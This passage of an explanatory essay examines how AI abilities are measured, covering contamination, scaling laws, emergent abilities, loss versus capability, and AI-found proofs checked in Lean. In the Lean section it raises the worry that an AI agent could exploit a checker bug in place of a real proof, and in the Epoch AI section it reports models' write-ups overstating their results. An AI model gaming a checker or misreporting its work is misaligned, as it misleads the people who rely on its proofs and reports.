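Kelly and colleagues also had four people answer each original question with pen and paper. They were right 91 per cent of the time on the questions in the final set. That is lower than the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. The people did not take the test of sixteen answers in a row. If their errors fell at random, they would pass only 21 per cent of families, but the true figure would surely be higher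 because people's errors cluster as well.

Different tasks are difficult for people and for models. In the larger set of candidate questions, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. This gives some support to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), which calls it misleading to measure AI with tests of human ability. We can assume that a person who translates an ancient inscription can also count mugs, because the two abilities go together in people, but a model's success or failure at one task doesn't justify the same kind of assumption about the other.

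### Has the model seen the test?

A correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning if the question and its answer were in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. One way to measure it is to write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the scores. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), with more than a thousand new problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models scored about the same on both sets.

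Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions from scratch and keep 432 of the 544 private. The models could not have learned from unpublished questions, even though 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the team had finished collecting questions.

Contamination can also involve the format of a test. ARC's data files use digits for colours. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that some models named the right colours without being told which digit stood for which. Their training data must have included ARC puzzles. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained its o3 preview on the public practice puzzles. Such training gives a model practice with the kinds of rules that ARC's designers like, though it doesn't reveal the answers to hidden puzzles.

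Knowing the public ARC-AGI-3 games seems to help little with the hidden ones. One competitor told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict a system's leaderboard rank. The player has to work out each hidden game's rules while playing it, so memorised answers can't explain a nearly perfect score.

Practice on similar games might explain part of it. Chollet's definition counts such practice as experience, which lowers the credit for the resulting skill. The number of actions a model takes in a new game measures only the experience it gathers there. Developers do not publish how many puzzles and games their models practised on beforehand, so outsiders cannot work out how efficiently the models learned, in Chollet's sense. For the grid puzzles, at least, training on internet text is not essential. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from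 scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, slightly below Claude Opus 4.5's score a year earlier.

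## Measurements of how ability grows with scale

The same kind of training can produce both a model that fails most tests and one that passes most of them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder family of language models comes in six sizes. The research group Epoch AI rates each one on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale.

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 |
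|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 87 | 102 | 107 | 113 | 116 | 119 |

The description "simulation and pattern-finding" fits all six models equally well. It doesn't mention size, so nobody could use it to predict that the largest model would do best, or by how much. Ability also depends on things other than size. Phi-3-mini, a 2024 Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scores 117 on the same index, while LLaMA-65B, a Meta model that is a year older and 17 times as large, scores 110.

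### A formula for the loss

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to measurements, that relates a network's loss to its size and to the amount of data or computing power that went into training it. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

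where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as it sees more text. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.183 + 0.311 ≈ 2.18 for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, and 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 for one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The smaller model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 9, and the larger one about 1 in 7. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computing. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss to 1.81, an improvement about half as large.

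Both examples use 20 tokens per parameter, this work's rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that earlier models such as GPT-3 were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, and that some developers now deliberately use far more than 20 because a small model is cheaper to run.

The constants are less certain than the general shape of the curve. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed the data and found that the published constants did not fit the data well. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results from a different collection of text and got E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and 0.353 for both exponents. With these constants, the formula gives losses of 2.22 and 2.02 for the two example models.

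Extrapolation is even harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the runs in the original data that used less compute, then used it to predict runs that used more. The formula described the full data set well, but its predictions were poor for runs that used 50 times as much compute, and they got worse as the gap widened.

### What the average hides

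Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show which abilities a model will have, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 4 to 1. The model's typical probability for the right token then rises from 2 to 37 per cent on those tokens, but the overall loss falls by only 0.00003, too little to notice on a chart. A very slight improvement in placing commas could lower the loss by the same amount.

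*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives an extreme example of the difference between loss and ability. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to a token that sometimes occurs, but it could still be extremely capable.

### Sudden abilities and strict scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On short arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and larger versions did much better, starting at 13 billion. The paper lists dozens of such cases.

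Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. In this made-up series, each model has ten times the computing of the one before:

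| Relative computing | Each token right | Average tokens right, out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Accuracy per token rises steadily, while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, each of the first two models would more likely than not get none right and so seem to have no ability.

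Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two strict scoring rules. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, the jumps in its scores mostly became gradual improvement. They also scored image networks more strictly, which made the networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

This explanation is convincing for many of the curves, but it doesn't make the abilities predictable. To predict the last row of the table, someone would have had to know in advance which task to test, and then measure accuracy per token on it in the smaller models. The strict score is also often the one that matters, because a program with nine out of ten tokens right usually doesn't run.

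### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Until recently, outsiders had little data on how the loss of the leading commercial models had changed. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss figures for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures give log-perplexity, another name for average pretraining loss, on text from OpenAI's own code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that log-perplexity measures token prediction, not success at tasks. Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

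Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss:

| Loss | Abilities |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solving a series of long-standing open problems in mathematics |
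| 0.68 to 0.70 | Expected, but unknown |

A drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right token rises from 37 to 47 per cent. Someone who knew only those figures would be unlikely to guess that they separate a chatbot from a system that solves open problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki forecasts that models at the lowest level will have new abilities that people don't yet have tests for.

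*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, steady growth in computing would instead make the loss fall more and more slowly. But that formula describes one training method at different sizes, and its constants change when a developer improves the method or the data.

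gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, offers an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and took advantage of computing power that it had not yet used for this purpose. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and it may not continue at that slope.

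Part of the change could also come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how it splits text into tokens, which affects the loss per token, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may make them look better than they are. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with public parameters on code, web pages and other text, and found that the three were closely correlated. This weakens Ord's objection for those models but doesn't test it for OpenAI's.

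### More ability at the same loss

The loss of OpenAI's pretrained models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Over the same period, the models' scores on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. Most of that improvement must have come from training after pretraining and from reasoning at length before answering.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point in a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the reply, gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the index:

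| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Of the four models, GPT-4.5 predicts text best, but it scores below both reasoning models. Epoch's own scores for these models differ by no more than two points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

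Loss still carries a lot of information. Ivanov found that an equation with two inputs, pretraining loss and release date, accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in index scores among his 19 models. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best scores among models with public parameters. The release date stands in for everything developers improved outside pretraining, so the equation can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of other advances.

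The index also began rising faster, but at a different time from the acceleration in the loss. Its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. The apparent size of the acceleration depends on the test. Epoch AI checked four measures and found no acceleration in one of them, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind.

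The timing also varies between companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration occurred in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. That difference would fit a new training method that the companies adopted at different times, but would be hard to explain as a direct effect of size.

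### Why one network learns so many things

Pretraining scores a network's predictions across all its text, including recipes, proofs, court rulings and computer code. Any skill that improves some predictions lowers the loss, so gradient descent favours it whether or not a developer intended it. A small network has room only for skills that help often, while a larger one with more data can also learn rarer ones.

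Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn separate skills roughly in order of how often they are useful, and that the many small gains add up to a smooth curve. A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that skill number k matters for a share 1/(k(k+1)) of all tokens, which is a half for the first skill, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. Each skill is all or nothing, and learning it removes a loss of 1 on its tokens. Because

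1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1),

the shares of all the skills that a network still lacks after learning the first n add up to exactly 1/(n+1). The avoidable loss is 0.1 after nine skills and 0.01 after 99. Every skill arrives suddenly, yet the total follows a smooth curve, which would look the same whether skill 50 was chess notation or Latin grammar.

Skills can also share parts, which makes new skills easier to learn. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses the same feature for adding 6 and 9 when it does sums and when it predicts the year of a journal volume. The variety of the data matters as much as the size of the network. A larger AlphaZero trained only on chess would get better at chess but wouldn't learn Latin, because nothing in its training rewards Latin.

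The leading models combine this breadth with deliberate practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results for a single model on mathematics, medicine, law, hacking and office work, among other things, and mentions targeted training for professional environments as well as pretraining. Some of the variety is therefore OpenAI's choice. The gains over the company's previous leading model were very uneven:

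| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing printed string quartets | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Exploiting recent software flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp) | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Life sciences (LifeSciBench) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

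Web search scores had little room left for improvement, but life sciences scores had plenty and barely changed. The string quartet score gives partial credit because it is based on how many corrections a transcription needs, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. Models between these two in size or training might still have shown a gradual rise. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much printed music it used to train either model, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from scale, new data or training aimed at the task.

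## The record on open research problems and real work

Test questions can leak into training data, and developers can train a model on similar puzzles. An unsolved problem is a stricter test because there is no answer to copy. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open questions in mathematics and computer science. What these results show about machine learning depends on what the models, people and other software each contributed, and on how we know the proofs are right.

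### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write mathematical proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules.

Suppose a model has to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To get from n to n + 1, it has to add the next odd number, 2n + 1, but it writes 2n − 1 instead. Lean rejects the step and displays the equation it could not establish, n² + 2n − 1 = (n + 1)². The model reads the message, corrects the number and tries again. A system can repeat this loop thousands of times without a person. Lean checks every step of a proof, whereas the answer keys used in reinforcement learning usually cover only the final answer.

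The kernel guarantees only that the code proves the statement in the file. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone's definition of "prime" accidentally included all odd numbers, Lean would accept a one-line proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. So a person has to check the definitions, or the proof has to use ones that experts have already checked, such as those in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

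Proofs in Lean also require details that people skip. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, the blog he co-writes, gives an example from a well-known proof about randomised algorithms. The proof requires n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1. With k = 2, this fails at n = 3, where the value is 9/8, and holds from n = 5 onwards, so a Lean proof has to treat short inputs separately. The proof also requires a fast way to combine a few strings of bits with XOR and OR. Fortnow had thought the existence of such a method too obvious to mention, but proving it in Lean is very complicated.

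The kernel itself may contain bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding them that year. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for, though Breitner has not seen one do so unprompted. The usual protection is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

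### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying conditions on three variables each, needs at least 2^(cn) steps when there are n variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs a number of steps that grows roughly like

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

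The exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever c is, the factor eventually falls below it, so the hypothesis is false. But the factor shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and with the unknown constant set to 1 for illustration, it takes these values:

| Number of variables | Factor multiplying n |
|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1 |
| About 10¹⁹ | 0.75 |
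| About 10⁷⁷ | 0.5 |
| About 10³⁰⁸ | 0.31 |

The algorithm is therefore a discovery about what is possible in principle. Fortnow expects no version of it will beat the programs engineers already use for such problems.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens "with no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper's 92 references include work on tensors and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system from algebra, as well as on 3-SAT. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found an algorithm with the same running time on the same day. OpenAI's first write-up was unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

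Both companies also produced Lean proofs, for which the choice of formal statement matters. OpenAI's Lean proof has (log log n)² in the exponent where its paper has log log n. Either version disproves the hypothesis, but the theorem checked in Lean is slightly weaker than the one in the paper. AI models compared Anthropic's Lean statement with the paper. An outside volunteer has since read both companies' formal statements by hand. Another volunteer, working with Claude, reported checks that extend the result from the theoretical machine in the Lean proofs to a model of an ordinary computer.

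Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof of the result that gives up some speed for clarity. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

In a unique game, each condition links two variables so that the value of either determines the other. For example, let a, b and c each be 0, 1 or 2, and let the conditions be b = a + 1, c = b + 1 and a = c, counting modulo 3. The first two make c equal to a + 2, which contradicts the third, so at most two of the three conditions can hold.

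We can easily check whether all the conditions in such a game can hold at once by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. The Unique Games Conjecture is about games where they can't all hold. According to the conjecture, for every ε > 0, if the variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games where a share of at least 1 − ε of the conditions can hold together from games where a share of at most ε can. For ε = 0.01, these shares are 99 per cent and 1 per cent. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

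The conjecture matters because it would settle how well fast algorithms can approximate many other problems. One is dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known algorithm always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the conjecture on 6 October, with a Lean version. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The construction in this kind of proof is the method for turning a problem already known to be hard into a unique game, and finding it is most of the work.

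According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI published the proof in a release of more than 700 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but its system had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given. The collection therefore shows what the system can do at its best, rather than how it usually performs on a problem chosen in advance.

### The Riemann hypothesis

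In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. This is equivalent to a bound on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number. For example, there are 455,052,511 primes up to ten billion, and the estimate is too high by 3,104. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number, which is 100,000 for ten billion.

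In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked to, but had found a new result about the zeta function along the way. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a complete proof that he had found with Claude.

Part of the idea is old. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every point of a set is a root repeated ten times, the set has at most 100 points. Stepanov's method uses polynomials like this to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. Mathematicians find repeated roots by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method did not carry over to ordinary primes.

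Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive step. Claude's idea was to imitate repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand lifts. Alpöge had steered the work towards a setting where two earlier ideas could be combined.

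*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood deductions. The estimate uses the theta lifts to put an upper limit on certain sums over primes, in windows from a number Y to Y^(3/2). A zero to the right of the critical line would violate that limit. Because the zeta function has a mirror symmetry, a zero to the left would imply one to the right, so the limit rules out both.

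Alpöge published no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. A prose version he had drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The formal statement was less of a problem than it had been for 3-SAT, because Mathlib already contained one that experts had vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

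Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks on the university's computers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a second checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

### Theorems and understanding

The kernel can establish that a theorem is true without anyone knowing why. When Maier wrote, two days after the release, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole Riemann proof. The mathematician Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

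Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). He too regards understanding as the goal of mathematics, but he thinks Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Proof and understanding are now "two quite different things", he wrote, and throwing the proof away would have helped nobody. He ended the post by saying that work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin. A reader added that mathematicians have long accepted the classification of finite simple groups, although no one person understands the whole proof.

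People can also check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours verifying every step of a difficult manuscript. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

Something similar is now happening with the Riemann proof, and the hardest part is taking the longest. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which had grown to 265 pages by 22 November, derives the hypothesis from a main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026) builds on other people's simplifications to give a much shorter derivation, but it also omits the proof of the key arithmetic bound. People can therefore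 explain how the estimate implies the hypothesis, but these accounts don't yet explain the estimate itself, which is the part of the proof that uses Claude's theta lifts.

Some AI proofs are less opaque. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it rules out zeros in a strip but doesn't require them to lie on the critical line. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have unpacked the AI's proof of it, and one called the implications "staggering".

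These objections are mostly about what people understand, and they don't settle what the model understands. Fortnow mentions that a reader stuck in a proof can now ask an AI for help, so a model can explain at least some of the steps. Explaining why the whole argument works is harder, and a 250,000-page draft suggests that Claude had not found a short explanation either.

### What the network did and what the system did

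The results differ in how much help the network had:

| Result | Known contribution of people | Known contribution of AI | Formal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT algorithm (Anthropic) | Improving the presentation | The core algorithm | Lean proof written and reviewed by AI models |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Giving the system a list of problems | The proof and its new construction | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Choosing the approach and steering the work | The theta-lift idea and most of the technical work | Lean, with Mathlib's statement and several independent checkers |
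| Navier–Stokes equations | Directing the agents | The proof, by 10,000 agents working together | Lean |

The last result, which OpenAI announced in September, is that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine reports that the 10,000 agents ran on an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that producing and verifying the Lean version took another 17 hours, using GPT-6 Astra.

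Of these four, the 3-SAT algorithm is the clearest evidence about what a network can do, because a single model found the core of the algorithm without human help. The model used 14 million tokens that it wrote and read back, so "network" here has to include that text.

A made-up case shows how much a checker can add. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and the model guesses each step correctly once in 100 tries. If the system checks only complete proofs, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts. If it checks each step before moving on to the next, the same model will need about 10,000 guesses on average to finish the proof.

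Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful. A system could add valid but useless facts to its file forever, and the kernel would accept them all. The network, or whoever is directing it, has to decide which intermediate results are worth proving. In the Riemann proof, no checker could have proposed replacing repeated roots with theta lifts. Lean made a very long argument dependable, which neither a person nor a network could have done alone.

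It is harder to separate the network's contribution from that of the people who use it. Calegari thinks Alpöge is perhaps better than any other individual at getting proofs out of AI, but cannot tell how much of that is skill and how much is access to stronger models and more computing power. The models also all learned from centuries of human mathematics, including Stepanov's method. Human mathematicians depend on earlier work in the same way, though they read far less of it.

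### Work without a proof checker

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested two models' ability to invent a method for training neural networks. It compared their methods with a recent one that people had invented and the models had not seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 per cent.

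Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether they can invent a method themselves.

The contrast with the proofs has several possible causes. The models that produced the 3-SAT and Navier–Stokes results were unreleased and may have been stronger. OpenAI also reported its successes from a long list of problems, while Epoch AI chose one task in advance. A system that solves one open problem in ten will fail a test of one such problem nine times out of ten.

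Weaker feedback is probably another cause. A training experiment takes time and money, its result varies by chance, and a method that works on a small network may fail on a large one. Lean rejects a proof that doesn't establish its theorem, but no comparable check rejects a wrong conclusion from an experiment. In Epoch AI's test, the models' write-ups overstated their results.

Models have also improved at tasks that have no formal checker. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard in 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per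 cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

By this measure, the best model still falls short of the professional in most projects. Part of the reason may be that models perform unevenly, even on easy questions, and a client can reject a whole project for one misplaced element in a drawing. The client usually receives a single delivery, whereas a mathematician can discard a hundred bad attempts and publish the good one.

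### Patterns plus trial and error

A defender of the two-part description could accept all these results and still say that the models recombined patterns from published mathematics and kept trying until something passed the checker. Some experts have described particular results in much the same way. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture that experts believed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematical research, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). The mathematical tools were known, though apparently nobody had used them on this problem.

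Scientific American described another AI proof from 2026 as combining methods people had already tried and getting slightly further with them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that people had missed such proofs because experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expected AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

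The trial-and-error half of the reply is accurate if it means trying well-chosen ideas and dropping those that fail, which mathematicians also do. It can't mean blind guessing, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens, and 14 million tokens is enough for only 14,000 of them. Choosing the best of 14,000 attempts can produce a success if the model's chance on each attempt is one in several thousand, but not if that chance is negligible. The model must therefore rule out nearly all the possibilities before anything is checked.

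"Recombining patterns" also excludes nothing if "pattern" is used broadly. Lean verified that the Riemann proof follows from three standard axioms by fixed logical rules, so every step is an instance of something known, but the same is true of any formal proof by a person.

A learner that finds patterns only in the narrow sense, by replacing familiar fragments with equivalent ones, should succeed where a close variant of the proof already exists and fail where it doesn't. The May result and the one that got more out of known methods may fit this account. The Riemann proof fits it less well. It was modeled on Stepanov's argument, which breaks at the repeated roots when whole numbers replace finite fields, and the literature had no ready substitute for that step. Moshkovitz's judgment of the Unique Games proof also counts against this account. It is one expert's opinion, but she knew from her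 own work which constructions people had tried.

Both laboratories' models reached the same running time for 3-SAT on the same day. The necessary ideas may already have been in the literature, available to anyone able to combine tensors with logic. Or two capable problem-solvers may have taken similar approaches because few approaches produce that result. Human mathematicians have often made the same discovery at about the same time, and historians offer both explanations for that too.

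### From results to mechanisms

Such a record is most useful as evidence against claims about AI's limits. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, and that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he had not imagined AI would find the proofs itself within five years. He now believes that settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, requires new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own. Unlike Doctorow's claim about comprehension, this claim is about a specific task, so a result could refute it.

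The record is much weaker evidence of how the models work. Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, so its result is trustworthy however the author found the proof. For the same reason, the result doesn't show whether the author found it by a lucky guess, a systematic search or a deep insight.

The text of a proof shows which intermediate results the system eventually used, but not how it came to try them. A model's own account may also be wrong. For example, an explanation generated by Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when the model's internal computation had done something else. A log of all 14 million tokens would show the abandoned attempts and the order of the ideas, but not what the network computed to produce each token.

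To find that out, researchers would have to trace the computation inside the model, as they did in the Dallas and Austin example. That trace covered a single word of output, and even on short prompts their method usually gave no satisfying explanation.
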